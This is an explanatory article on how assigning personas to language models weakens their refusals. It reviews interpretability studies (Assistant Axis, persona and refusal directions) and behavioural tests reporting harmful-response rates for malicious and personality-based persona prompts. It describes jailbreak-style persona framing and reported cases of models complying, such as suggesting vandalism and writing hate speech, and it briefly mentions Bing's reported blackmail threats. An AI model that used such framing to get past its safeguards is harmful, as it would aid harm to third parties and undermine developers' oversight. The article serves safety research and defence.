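# Persona and perspective steering as a route around language model safeguards

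## What it means to ask a model to speak as someone else

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Users often ask chat products built on these models to answer as someone else, such as a historical figure, a character in a novel or a typical voter in some region. The person, character or type of person that a model speaks as is its *persona*. *Perspective steering* means asking a model to answer from a stated view, or as someone who holds it. Most of these requests are harmless, but they can also draw out harmful material that the model would decline to give if asked directly.

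Developers try to prevent harmful answers with *safeguards*, which include training, written rules and automatic filters. The safeguard users see most often is a *refusal*, a reply in which the model declines all or part of a request.

Suppose a user asks a chat model for a speech by an activist who defends break-ins at animal-testing laboratories, and the model writes one. The user then asks the model, still in character as the activist, how to get past the laboratory's locks. The speech expresses a *viewpoint*, meaning an opinion or value. An answer about the locks would provide *operational content*, meaning detail that would help someone carry out a harmful act. The difficulty is that a good safeguard would allow the speech and block the answer, even though the same character gives both.

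### How a text predictor comes to have a character

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the result as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which gives the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far. To generate text, the program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats.

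Predicting text well requires some model of the people in it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. A plausible next sentence depends on what each of them knows and wants. The same goes for a speech by Barack Obama or a discussion on a web forum. Since the training text contains many novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews, a model fresh from pre-training can voice many characters. If the text so far announces a rally against animal testing, the likely continuation is a rally speech, and the prediction task does not favour a courteous assistant over the activist.

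A developer can get a rough assistant out of such a model by writing the beginning of a script that describes a helpful AI in conversation with a user and gives some sample dialogue. The model then writes the AI's next line. Marks and colleagues mention an early version that used fourteen sample conversations. The second stage, post-training, makes the character more dependable. Developers use feedback from people or another language model to reinforce helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies and make inaccurate or harmful ones less likely. If training repeatedly favours replies that decline dangerous requests, declining becomes part of how the character behaves. The result is the *default assistant*, the helpful character that a model plays after training when nobody assigns it another. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a plain-language account from the company that makes the Claude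 models, accordingly describes users as talking to a character in a story and not to the AI itself.

On this account post-training refines one character and leaves the others available. Marks and colleagues offer some homely evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when a user asked why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", which makes sense if the assistant draws on the human characters of the training text. They are unsure how complete the account is, and in particular whether a model might have some agency of its own behind the character. Shanahan and colleagues, writing about models before post-training, reject that idea: there is no authentic voice underneath, and a user who coaxes out abuse has found another character. The problem with the locks arises on either view. If refusal is a habit of the default assistant, a user who calls up somebody else may get a speaker without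 the habit. (What happens inside the network at that point is a separate question, which researchers have studied by measuring its activations.)

Shanahan and colleagues prefer to compare the model to an improvising performer. The comparison with an actor can mislead, because an actor learns a part in advance and sticks to it. They illustrate the difference with the game of twenty questions. If a user asks a model to think of an object, questions it, then gives up and requests the answer, the model will name something that fits its replies. If it generates that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits equally well, because it never chose one at the start. A persona works in a similar way. The opening instructions sketch it, and each further exchange extends or overwrites the sketch. By the time the user in the example asks about locks, the conversation already contains a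 page of the activist's rhetoric, which is part of what the model is continuing.

### Where a user or developer can set the persona

A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with its source. A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that whoever runs the service puts before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. A *user message* is what the user types. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, divides the hidden instructions into system messages, which come from OpenAI, and developer messages, which come from whoever builds an application on the model.

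The labels determine which instruction a model should follow when instructions conflict. OpenAI ranks its own root rules highest, and no message can override them. System messages come next, then developer messages, then user messages. Guidelines rank lowest and are defaults that context alone can override. In OpenAI's example, a user's request to speak like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing, even though the user never mentions swearing.

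A persona can come in at several of these levels. The maker of a history app might write in the developer message that the model is Robespierre, and a user might ask for the activist in an ordinary message. A character can also develop over a long conversation without anyone assigning it. Researchers mostly use the system prompt because it lets them ask many characters the same questions. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles and had a *judge model*, a language model that labels other models' replies, sort the answers by how far the model had taken on the role. Some replies dropped all mention of being an AI. Others kept the AI's identity but borrowed a few of the role's traits, and some showed no sign of the role or refused it. With roles close to the default assistant, models typically kept their identity as an AI. When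 told to be a lawyer, for example, they offered legal advice as a language model. Models therefore do not always take on the character they are given, and a test that counts only the instructions will miss this.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. thezvi's comparison of the old and new texts, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, calls the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged". So under the document, the activist's persona can permit anger and contested opinions, wherever it was set, but not anything that a root rule forbids. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

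### What perspective steering is for

Novelists ask models to voice convincing villains. A debating student may want the best case against her own position so she can practise answering it, and a history class can learn from questioning a model that plays a convinced defender of the divine right of kings. Survey researchers ask models to answer as members of different groups would, to test a questionnaire before paying real respondents. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) adds public deliberation and mental health support to these uses.

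In each of these cases, somebody has asked for the perspective. OpenAI's current rules distinguish this from a model guessing which perspective to take. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users and developers may explicitly request a perspective, but that the model should not infer one from what it thinks a person wants to hear. In one of the new examples, a user who once described themselves as a committed Democrat later asks about a Supreme Court decision. The right answer gives the arguments of both supporters and critics. If the user had asked for a Democrat's reading of the case, a one-sided answer would have been accurate.

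Sorensen and colleagues place this practice among three ways in which a model can serve people who disagree:

- *Overton pluralism* is the aim that a model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, a name that comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public finds acceptable.
- *Steerable pluralism* is the aim that a model can faithfully adopt whichever reasonable perspective a user asks for.
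- *Distributional pluralism* is the aim that a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would, so that, in the example of Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, an opinion that 70% of people hold appears 70% of the time.

Asked about laboratory break-ins, the Overton model would present the reasonable positions but might omit the activist's, since an answer counts as reasonable only if some evidence supports it or a significant share of people agree with it. The distributional model would defend break-ins about as often as the public does, which is presumably seldom. Only the steerable model would argue the activist's case in full whenever a user asked, provided that its developers considered the activist's position acceptable.

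Steerable pluralism therefore requires a model to voice opinions that it would not volunteer. Standard training from human feedback works against this. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Steerable Pluralism* that it reduces preferences to a single score, which can reflect only what users want on average. Sorensen and colleagues cite studies in which the default views of many models skew male, White, American, liberal and wealthy. A model that nobody can move from such a default is of little use to people who do not share it, or to the debating student. The definition also requires faithfulness, which means that the answer must be consistent with the perspective or follow from it. A model speaking as an activist would not meet this requirement if it stopped every few sentences to condemn burglary.

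Models are moderately good at speaking as someone else, and they improve with training. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) tested models on 1,498 questions from American opinion surveys, asking them to pick the answer that a given group chose most often. For example, a model asked to answer as a liberal whether the government should do more for people in need should choose more assistance. GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, chose correctly 66.3% of the time. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller open model, rose from 53.5% to 72.3% after training that rewarded right answers. Because the questions are multiple-choice and test only for a group's most common answer, a model could score well with a crude picture of the group. Ziems and colleagues note that models tend towards stereotypes when they speak for demographic groups.

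Advocates of steerability also want limits on it. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers may disallow some attributes, such as hate speech, and admit that any such list will be partly subjective. Their proposal covers which perspectives a model may adopt, but it doesn't cover what a model should do when an acceptable perspective comes with a request for dangerous help, as in the case of the activist and the locks.

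### Three outcomes that people confuse

When someone reports that a persona got a model to "say something harmful", the report can refer to three quite different things.

In writing the activist's speech, the model may have voiced a repugnant view. The speech might call the burglars heroes and treat the laboratory's property rights as worthless. Many readers will object to it, and some will worry that it persuades people. But it contains nothing that would help anyone break in, and the laboratory's own security staff might have reason to read it.

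The model may have produced text that is itself harmful. Suppose the user has the activist write to a named technician at the laboratory, and the reply is a page of threats and abuse, ready to send. The page can harm the technician who reads it even if it contains no instructions. Targeted hate against an ethnic or religious group is also harmful in itself.

The model may instead have given operational content, such as a method for defeating a lock, which works equally well whether the activist, a locksmith or the default assistant explains it. A rough check is to remove the character's voice and opinions and see whether the remainder would help a burglar. An answer about the locks would still contain instructions, whereas only an argument about animals would remain of the speech.

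Real replies can mix the three. A speech urging a crowd to enter a particular building tonight is both an expression of a view and incitement, and people will disagree about the boundary between the two. Fiction is often easier than it looks, because a thriller can show the activist getting through the door without giving a method that would work outside the book.

The distinction also affects how to read research. The *harmful-response rate*, the share of test replies that a judge labels harmful, is higher if the judge counts offensive opinions as well as usable help. Zhang and colleagues ran a moderation filter over the reasoning that Llama 3 8B wrote about moral dilemmas, and the share flagged as offensive rose from 7.75% to 10.05% after the model was trained for steerability. The filter classified nearly all of the flagged passages as violence. This figure measures offensive language,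 so it is weak evidence of whether the model had become more willing to help someone do harm.

Concern about personas goes back to the first year of mass-market chatbots. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot reported threats of blackmail and declarations of love, and tests that year showed that assigning a model a persona raises the rate of harmful answers. Researchers have since studied why this happens and how to prevent it. Lu and colleagues concluded that post-training ties a model only loosely to its default character, and they tried to keep the model in that character.

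## How a persona weakens refusal inside the model

Developers reward chat models for following instructions and declining dangerous requests, and many also reward them for staying in character. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) describes several training methods that help a model hold a role, including Character-LLM, which teaches a model to stay in role even when a question does not suit the character.

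When a user asks the default assistant how to get past a laboratory's locks, refusing goes against the user's instruction but fits the assistant's character. Refusing as the activist would also break character, so the persona adds a reason to answer, though the reason to decline remains. Training may also have given the model little practice at weighing these reasons, if most of the refusals it learned from were replies to blunt requests and most of the role-play was harmless.

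This explanation fits what users see, but it leaves open what happens inside the network. The persona might hide the danger, so that the model processes the question about locks like any other line of dialogue. The model might instead register the danger but never form a refusal, or form one that doesn't affect the reply. The difference matters for defence, because a monitor that reads the network's internal signals could catch a request the model has registered as dangerous, even if the model answers it. The explanation also doesn't account for why some characters weaken refusal more than others, since a model can stay in character as an angel just as much as a demon.

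### Activations and directions

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and represents each token at every layer as a list of 4,096 numbers, called *activations*. Each layer computes an adjustment from these numbers and adds it to them, so the list is a running total, known as the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's list into probabilities for the next token.

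A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, so a *direction* has its ordinary geometric meaning there. Researchers usually find one by subtraction. For a refusal direction, they average the activations over many harmful requests, average them again over many harmless requests, and take the difference:

r = mean(h for harmful requests) − mean(h for harmless requests)

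Here h is the activation at a chosen layer and token. Researchers can *project* a new activation onto the direction to measure how far it points that way. They can also *steer* the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it runs, then seeing whether the replies change. Steering can show that the direction influences a behaviour, while projection can only show that the two are correlated.

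Researchers compare two directions using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if the directions point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In a space this large, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a cosine usually within about 0.03 of zero.

### From 275 roles to an Assistant Axis

In January 2026, Lu and colleagues used these tools to map the characters that three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) can play. They combined the five system prompts for each of their 275 roles with 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how one views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 replies for each role. They discarded replies in which the model had not taken on the role and averaged the activations over all the tokens in the rest. The resulting average is a *role vector*,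 which represents the model's activations when it plays a given role, such as a pirate. A role could have separate vectors for full and partial performances, so each model had between 377 and 463 vectors.

They then applied *principal component analysis* to the role vectors. This standard method finds the direction along which a cloud of points spreads out most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. Surprisingly few of these components, between 4 and 19 depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the spread. The first component was also similar across models, with the roles' positions along it correlating above 0.92 between every pair of models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lay towards one end of it, and bards, ghosts and leviathans towards the other.

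Next, the researchers had each model answer the same questions as itself. Its average activation fell almost at the consultants' end of the leading component, within 3% of the edge of the range, but well inside the range on the other components they checked. In these models, then, characters differ from one another mainly in how much they resemble the default assistant. Lu and colleagues turned this finding into a direct measurement, the *Assistant Axis*:

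A = mean(h for default replies) − mean(v over fully played roles)

Here v is a role vector. A reply's internal activations resemble the default assistant's when their projection onto A is high, and another character's when it is low. The axis pointed in much the same direction as the leading component (their cosine was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model). Lu and colleagues still recommend the subtraction, because the leading component may not have the same meaning in other models.

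Part of the axis exists before post-training. The researchers steered models that had only been pre-trained towards the assistant end and had them complete sentences about their own job. The models then named jobs such as therapist and consultant more often, and religious callings less often. This fits the persona selection model.

The axis describes only part of what a model is doing. On ordinary chat replies, the components of this persona space accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations. Much of the rest presumably reflects topic and grammar.

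### Distance from the assistant and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues tested whether leaving the default character makes harm more likely. They built 2,750 opening exchanges by pairing each of the 275 roles with ten unrelated questions, and measured where each reply fell on the Assistant Axis. They then followed every opening with each of 440 harmful questions, one per conversation, and had a judge model label the answers.

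The further the opening reply was from the default assistant, the more often the next answer was harmful. The correlation was moderate, between r = 0.39 and r = 0.52, so position on the axis accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation between openings. Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, but openings far from it led to harm only for some characters. *Angel* and *demon* were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures distance from the default assistant and gives little information about the character that replaced it, so the activist and a saint could have the same score.

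The correlation doesn't show whether distance itself causes harmful answers, because an instruction to play a demon could both move the activations and invite harm. To test this, Lu and colleagues steered the models while giving them persona prompts designed to draw out harmful content. Steering towards the assistant end significantly reduced harmful answers, and steering away slightly increased them. The safer answers were seldom refusals. For example, when asked how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment, a model playing an eco-extremist suggested vandalism and cyber attacks without steering, but boycotts and complaints to regulators when steered towards the assistant end.

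A persona's influence also varies within a conversation. In one exchange, Qwen played a broker of inside information and at first consistently answered unethical questions. Its projection on the axis rose again as the user asked for ordinary explanations, and after enough of them it refused a question about fake passports in half of the repeated runs. Across many simulated conversations, the user's latest message was a good predictor of where the next reply would fall on the axis.

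The assistant axis also varies with the language of the conversation. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Its cosine similarity with the English axis was 0.911 for Spanish but only 0.378 for Swahili. In languages with less text on the web, the model's default state was closer to the role-playing end, so a persona may not need to move it as far. When they gave the model a persona prompt and a harmful request in nine languages, steering towards the assistant cut the share of clearly harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%. Steering away raised it only to 57.7%, possibly because the persona prompt had already moved the model most of the way. A language model translated all the material and no human checked it, so some of the differences between languages could come from the translations.

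### The persona-refusal experiment

In June 2026, Zhong and Li studied refusal itself in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B (*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*). Their persona was a disposition, with no name or history. They compared the models' activations under instructions to answer everything fully with those under instructions to withhold, and treated the difference as the direction of a *compliant persona*. They obtained a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests in the usual way.

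The compliant persona direction and the refusal direction were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, or angles of about 100 and 106 degrees. They pointed slightly against each other, by more than chance would explain, but if the persona were just refusal with the sign reversed, the cosine would be near −1. Both directions were also nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis. That could explain why steering along the axis gave Lu and colleagues more redirected answers than refusals, although they used different models.

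Zhong and Li then added the persona direction to the activations while each model responded to 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. They counted a reply as *refused* if it contained a stock phrase of refusal, and as a *bypass* if it did not and at least one of two automatic judges found it harmful. They called everything else *degenerate*. In some runs they also removed the persona component again:

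h′ = h − ⟨h, p⟩ p

In this equation, p is the persona direction, scaled to length one, and ⟨h, p⟩ is the projection of the activation h onto p. The step subtracts the part of the activation that lies along p and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. As a control, the researchers removed a random direction instead.

| Condition | Llama refused | Llama bypass | Llama degenerate | Qwen refused | Qwen bypass | Qwen degenerate |
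|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 69.0% | 5.1% | 25.9% |
| Persona added | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% | 31.9% | 30.0% | 38.0% |
| Persona added, then removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 67.1% | 6.4% | 26.5% |
| Persona added, then removed two layers later | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% | 75.7% | 12.8% | 11.5% |
| Persona added, random direction removed two layers later | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% | 32.3% | 30.4% | 37.4% |

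Adding the persona almost eliminated Llama's refusals. The refusals returned when the researchers removed the persona component, but not when they removed a random direction. Qwen refused less to begin with and showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

Zhong and Li also tested whether adding the refusal direction alongside the persona would restore refusals. When they added it at an early layer, Llama still refused only 2.6% of requests. Adding it at a late layer raised refusals to 42.8%, and adding it at two late layers raised them to 65.5%. They reasoned that if the persona had prevented the refusal signal from forming, the early addition should have restored refusals. Since only late additions helped, they inferred that the signal forms as usual and the persona then blocks its effect on the output.

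### How far the experiment supports a gate

The return to 96.8% is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhong and Li removed the persona component at the same layer where they had added it, which mostly undid the addition. They removed the random direction two layers further up, so the fair comparison is with removing the persona component there too. Doing so restored refusal to 85.9% in Llama, compared with 1.6% for the random direction, and to 75.7% in Qwen, compared with 32.3%. The effect is still large and specific to the persona direction. Two layers further up again, removing the persona component restored refusal only to 49.8% in Llama and 38.3% in Qwen, presumably because the added signal had by then spread into other parts of the activations.

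A bigger problem concerns the claim that the refusal had already formed. Zhong and Li added the persona late in the stack of layers, and information passes from earlier layers to later ones. The earlier layers therefore processed the request normally, and any refusal signal they produce was intact by design. The experiment shows that adding a persona late can block a refusal, but not that a persona prompt works the same way. Every layer processes the text of a prompt, so a persona prompt could interfere with refusal at any of them.

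Zhong and Li also argue that the persona cannot simply be cancelling refusal, because the two directions are nearly perpendicular. But a push at 100 degrees to the refusal direction still has about 18% of its length pointing against it, so a strong enough push could cancel much of the refusal. Low cosines are also poor evidence of independence. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) examined three families of chat models of about the same size and found that information about a persona was spread over roughly ten directions and did not show up in ordinary cosine similarity.

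More than half of Llama's replies under the added persona were neither refusals nor harmful. Zhong and Li describe such replies as typically incoherent or off-topic, but the category is probably more mixed, since a quarter of Qwen's replies fell into it with no intervention, and both models stayed fully coherent on 50 harmless questions with the persona added. The 42.2% bypass rate is also hard to interpret. A separate judge scored replies for usable detail, from 0 for none to 3 for several concrete steps, and Llama averaged 0.61, so many of the bypasses may have contained little operational content.

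The judges disagreed most about the runs in which refusal was added early. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, flagged 98.1% of Llama's replies in those runs as unsafe, but their average score for usable detail was only 0.01. The replies were neither recognisable refusals nor real help, so the failure of the early addition is weak evidence about where refusal gets lost.

### What persona prompts do to the same signals

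Other researchers have studied ordinary user prompts instead of adding a vector by hand. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that three small chat models encode harmfulness and refusal at different points in the input. At the last token of the user's message, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. A few tokens later, after the markers that close the user's turn, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

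Zhao and colleagues checked that harmfulness and refusal were separate signals by asking models whether a harmless request could cause harm. The correct answer was "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". That answer can sound like a refusal, but a model that judged the request harmful should have said yes. A model can therefore register harm without refusing. Some of the prompt templates they tested lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes also made the model judge the request harmless.

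Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, applied the same measurements to a well-known persona prompt in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. When the prompt succeeded, the model still registered the request as harmful, but the refusal signal was weak before the model began answering. Both signals rose strongly once the answer was under way, but too late to change its course. This suggests that under a real persona prompt the refusal is absent from the start rather than present but blocked.

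Chua and colleagues' measurement has two weaknesses. They looked only at prompts that had worked, and such prompts have a weak refusal signal almost by definition. They also measured mainly in late layers, where a signal that formed in the middle layers and then faded would look the same as one that never formed.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tests this idea more directly. It defines a persona direction as whatever a role-play prompt adds to the activations for a harmful request. If the prompt only blocks a refusal the model has already formed, removing the persona component should restore that refusal. On Mistral-7B, another small open model, a strong persona prompt drew harmful answers to 97.0% of requests, and removing the persona component only lowered this to 96.0%. Strengthening the refusal direction alone lowered it to 77.0%. Doing both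 lowered it to 5.0%, in a single run. So the persona was interfering with refusal, as Zhong and Li proposed, but removing it had little effect unless the researchers also strengthened the refusal direction. They intervened at a different point in the network from Zhong and Li, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other.

Bosco and Srinivasan also found a different geometry. In the residual stream of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, their persona directions had cosines of 0.52 to 0.76 with the refusal direction, while Zhong and Li's cosines were slightly negative. One possible reason is that a refusal direction built from harmful and harmless requests partly captures recognition of harm, and a prompt that introduces a scheming villain itself looks harmful. When Bosco and Srinivasan measured the output of the attention component, before the model adds it to the residual stream, the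 cosines were close to zero. Whether the directions are nearly perpendicular therefore depends on how they are defined and measured, so near-perpendicularity is weak evidence about mechanism.

Their transcripts also show that a model can start to refuse and then comply. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has a different architecture from the other models here, strengthening the refusal direction made 169 of 200 role-play replies open with a disclaimer, up from 13. A judge still found 30% of the replies harmful, because some complied after the disclaimer. The model is still continuing the text that set up the character, so it has to keep refusing well past the opening sentence.

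### Persona research beyond refusal

Some related work suggests that a model playing a persona keeps its assistant character underneath. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied Gemma-3-4B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents an activation as a combination of a few *features* from a dictionary of many thousands. At a middle layer, the default assistant shared 44 of the features they selected with the characters it role-played, but only 7 with the characters in stories it wrote. Amplifying certain features could bring the assistant back in the middle of a role-play, to comment on how it would play the part. The personas were a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog, and none was given a harmful request. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that models playing historical figures said what those figures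 would say, while their internal representation of what is true changed little. Chua and colleagues' persona prompt likewise left the model's recognition of harm in place.

Studies of *emergent misalignment* tie personas to refusal more closely. In emergent misalignment, a model trained further on one narrow kind of bad example, such as subtly harmful medical advice, also starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, produced the effect in four open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and compared them with models trained on good advice in the same fields. In the misaligned models, features for role-play and for "uncensored" characters had grown stronger, and features for refusal and assistant identity had grown weaker. In the 27-billion-parameter model, amplifying a single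 feature for a harmful character made 62% of replies to open-ended questions misaligned, compared with at most 35% after the harmful training itself. Amplifying random features had almost no effect in the three models for which the researchers report averages. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated the influential features and found stories about villains and domination, as one would expect if the characters come from pre-training.

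*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that emergent misalignment and prompts written to suit a malicious character involve overlapping internal representations. However, both studies first changed the models' weights. A persona prompt changes only the model's input, so the same features may respond differently.

Nobody appears to have repeated Zhong and Li's experiment on a larger model or on a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. Chua and colleagues extended their analysis of harm and refusal signals to models of 70 and 72 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues' largest model also had 70 billion parameters, but they used no reasoning models and switched off Qwen's thinking mode. The evidence on commercial models covers only their behaviour. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from ten organisations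 in long coding sessions and found that both reasoning and non-reasoning models could drift from their usual persona. Lu and colleagues had seen little drift in coding conversations, but those conversations lasted at most 15 turns.

Reasoning could either strengthen or weaken a persona's effect on refusal. Chua and colleagues found that the harm and refusal signals return once the answer has begun, which is too late for a model that answers at once. A model that first writes several paragraphs of reasoning might have time to act on them, unless it also reasons in character.

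## How much personas change harmful answers in tests

Researchers can test a model's behaviour without seeing its activations, so behavioural tests cover commercial models as well as open ones. Researchers usually ask a model the same set of harmful questions with and without a persona, then compare the two harmful-response rates. In the running example, they would ask the default assistant how to get past the laboratory's locks, then ask the activist in the same words. They use the same questions both times because models answer some harmful questions much more readily than others, which would otherwise affect the comparison.

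### How a persona test works

The run without a persona gives the *baseline*. If a model gives harmful answers 20% of the time with a persona, the persona could have had a large effect or none, depending on the baseline rate. Persona prompts also tend to add more than a character. If the reply is also framed as being for a novel, that framing may cause part of any change. To find out how much, researchers need another run that keeps the novel and drops the character.

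A model draws its tokens at random, so it may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. If it answers 10% of the time, a single try will miss this 90% of the time, and ten tries will miss it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Some researchers set the *temperature*, which controls the randomness, to zero, so the model always takes the most probable token. That makes a test easier to repeat, but it can hide failures that users would occasionally run into.

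The number of replies matters too. For a rate p measured on n independent replies, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way with 30 replies and 3 points with 1,100. The true margin is usually wider, because replies that share a persona or a question tend to have similar results.

Few teams can read thousands of replies, so a judge model labels them and people check a sample. Raw agreement between the judge and a person can be misleading. If each of them calls 80% of replies harmful, they will agree on 68% by chance alone (0.8² + 0.2²). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

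κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually call anything above about 0.6 substantial.

### Personas written to draw out harm

Lu and colleagues tested the three open models whose personas they had mapped, before steering them. They sampled 1,100 pairs of a persona and a question from a collection that Shah and colleagues built in 2023, which covers 44 categories of harm. Each persona is a system prompt describing a character likely to go along with a harmful request. Without the persona, the models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the questions. With it, they did so for between 65.3% and 88.5%, depending on the model.

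The judge model agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 replies. (If both had called 80% of them harmful, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.74.) The judge's errors cannot explain a gap this large. Even if, in every disagreement, the judge had wrongly called a harmless reply harmful, a similar error rate in the full test would lower the 65.3% only to about 57%.

These figures are a poor guide to ordinary role-play because the personas were written to suit harmful requests. They better reflect what a determined user could achieve with a ready-made collection of prompts. The same models often gave harmless answers after playing other characters, such as the angel in Lu and colleagues' two-turn test.

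The harmful-response rate also counts different kinds of harm equally. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B was asked, as an author who wants women subjugated, how to design institutions around women's supposed limitations. It proposed limiting women to advisory roles in politics, which is repugnant but gives no practical help with causing harm. The same model's suggestions as the eco-extremist were at least a step towards such help.

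### Ordinary personalities

A persona can raise the rate of harmful answers without mentioning crime or ideology. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 25 personality descriptions of about 50 words each, based on psychology's "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Ten changed a single trait, ten combined several, four drew on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and one was neutral. They put each description in the system prompt, asked about 380 questions in areas from medicine to cybersecurity, and used Llama Guard to label the replies.

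With a persona, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe replies 17.3% of the time on average, compared with 3.3% without one. The averages with a persona were higher in three newer models: 25.2% in Qwen3.5-9B, 28.9% in Qwen3.5-27B and 31.6% in Gemma-3-27B. Larger models were therefore not safer here. Two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, which played only ten of the personas, gave unsafe replies 15% to 18% of the time, so writing out its reasoning first does not make a model immune to a persona.

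The rate of harmful answers varied widely between personas, which the averages don't show. Llama's rate was 3.8%, close to the baseline, when it played someone highly conscientious and agreeable, but 41.4% with one of the single-trait personas. The ranking of personas by harmfulness was similar across models, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.96. Including more conscientious characters would presumably have lowered the averages, so they partly reflect which personas the researchers chose.

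The effect also depends on how the prompt presents the persona. Li and colleagues repeated the test with five harmless sample dialogues added to each description. Unsafe replies fell from 17.3% to 5.9% in Llama and from 31.6% to 2.8% in Gemma, but only by a few percentage points in the two Qwen models. To see whether the samples or the personality caused the drop, they gave Llama harmless samples with no persona. Its rate of unsafe replies was 2.8%, slightly below the baseline, which suggests that harmless sample dialogues reduce unsafe replies in some models even without a persona.

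Li and colleagues had three people label 100 replies, and the agreement among them was substantial (0.71 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that works for more than two raters). This shows that people can apply the labels consistently, but not how often the classifier agrees with them.

### Commercial models

The clearest comparison of commercial models with and without personas concerns hate speech. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to write in the voices of many different speakers, to produce varied examples for training hate-speech detectors. They inferred some of the speakers from posts on a notoriously hateful message board and took the rest from a general collection of personas. In a side experiment on three commercial models, they compared direct requests for negative content about an identity group with requests for a character's views. Each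 condition had 3,400 prompts, made from 100 personas and 34 groups.

| Model | Refused direct requests | Refused persona requests | Hate speech among replies in the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.2% | 29.5% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 79.9% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 87.7% | 4.3% |

With a persona, GPT-4o-mini refused fewer than a third of the requests, but the other two models still refused most of them. The persona prompts also presented the request as fiction, and no run used the fictional framing alone, so that framing may have caused some of the drop in refusals.

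The last column measures hate speech, which does not necessarily rise when refusals drop. It comes from the main run, in which each model received 155,380 prompts and six judges labelled its replies. A reply counted as hate speech if at least four judges agreed. Half of the prompts asked for the character's *positive* views of a group, and the models probably refused these less often. The share among hostile monologues must therefore be higher than 4%, though the table doesn't show by how much.

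The choice of speaker had a clear effect. In a separate breakdown of GPT-4o-mini's output, the judges found hate speech in 21.3% of replies for the message-board personas and 6.8% for the general ones. (Both figures are higher than the 3.6% for the model's output as a whole, which is hard to explain, so the contrast is more useful than the levels.)

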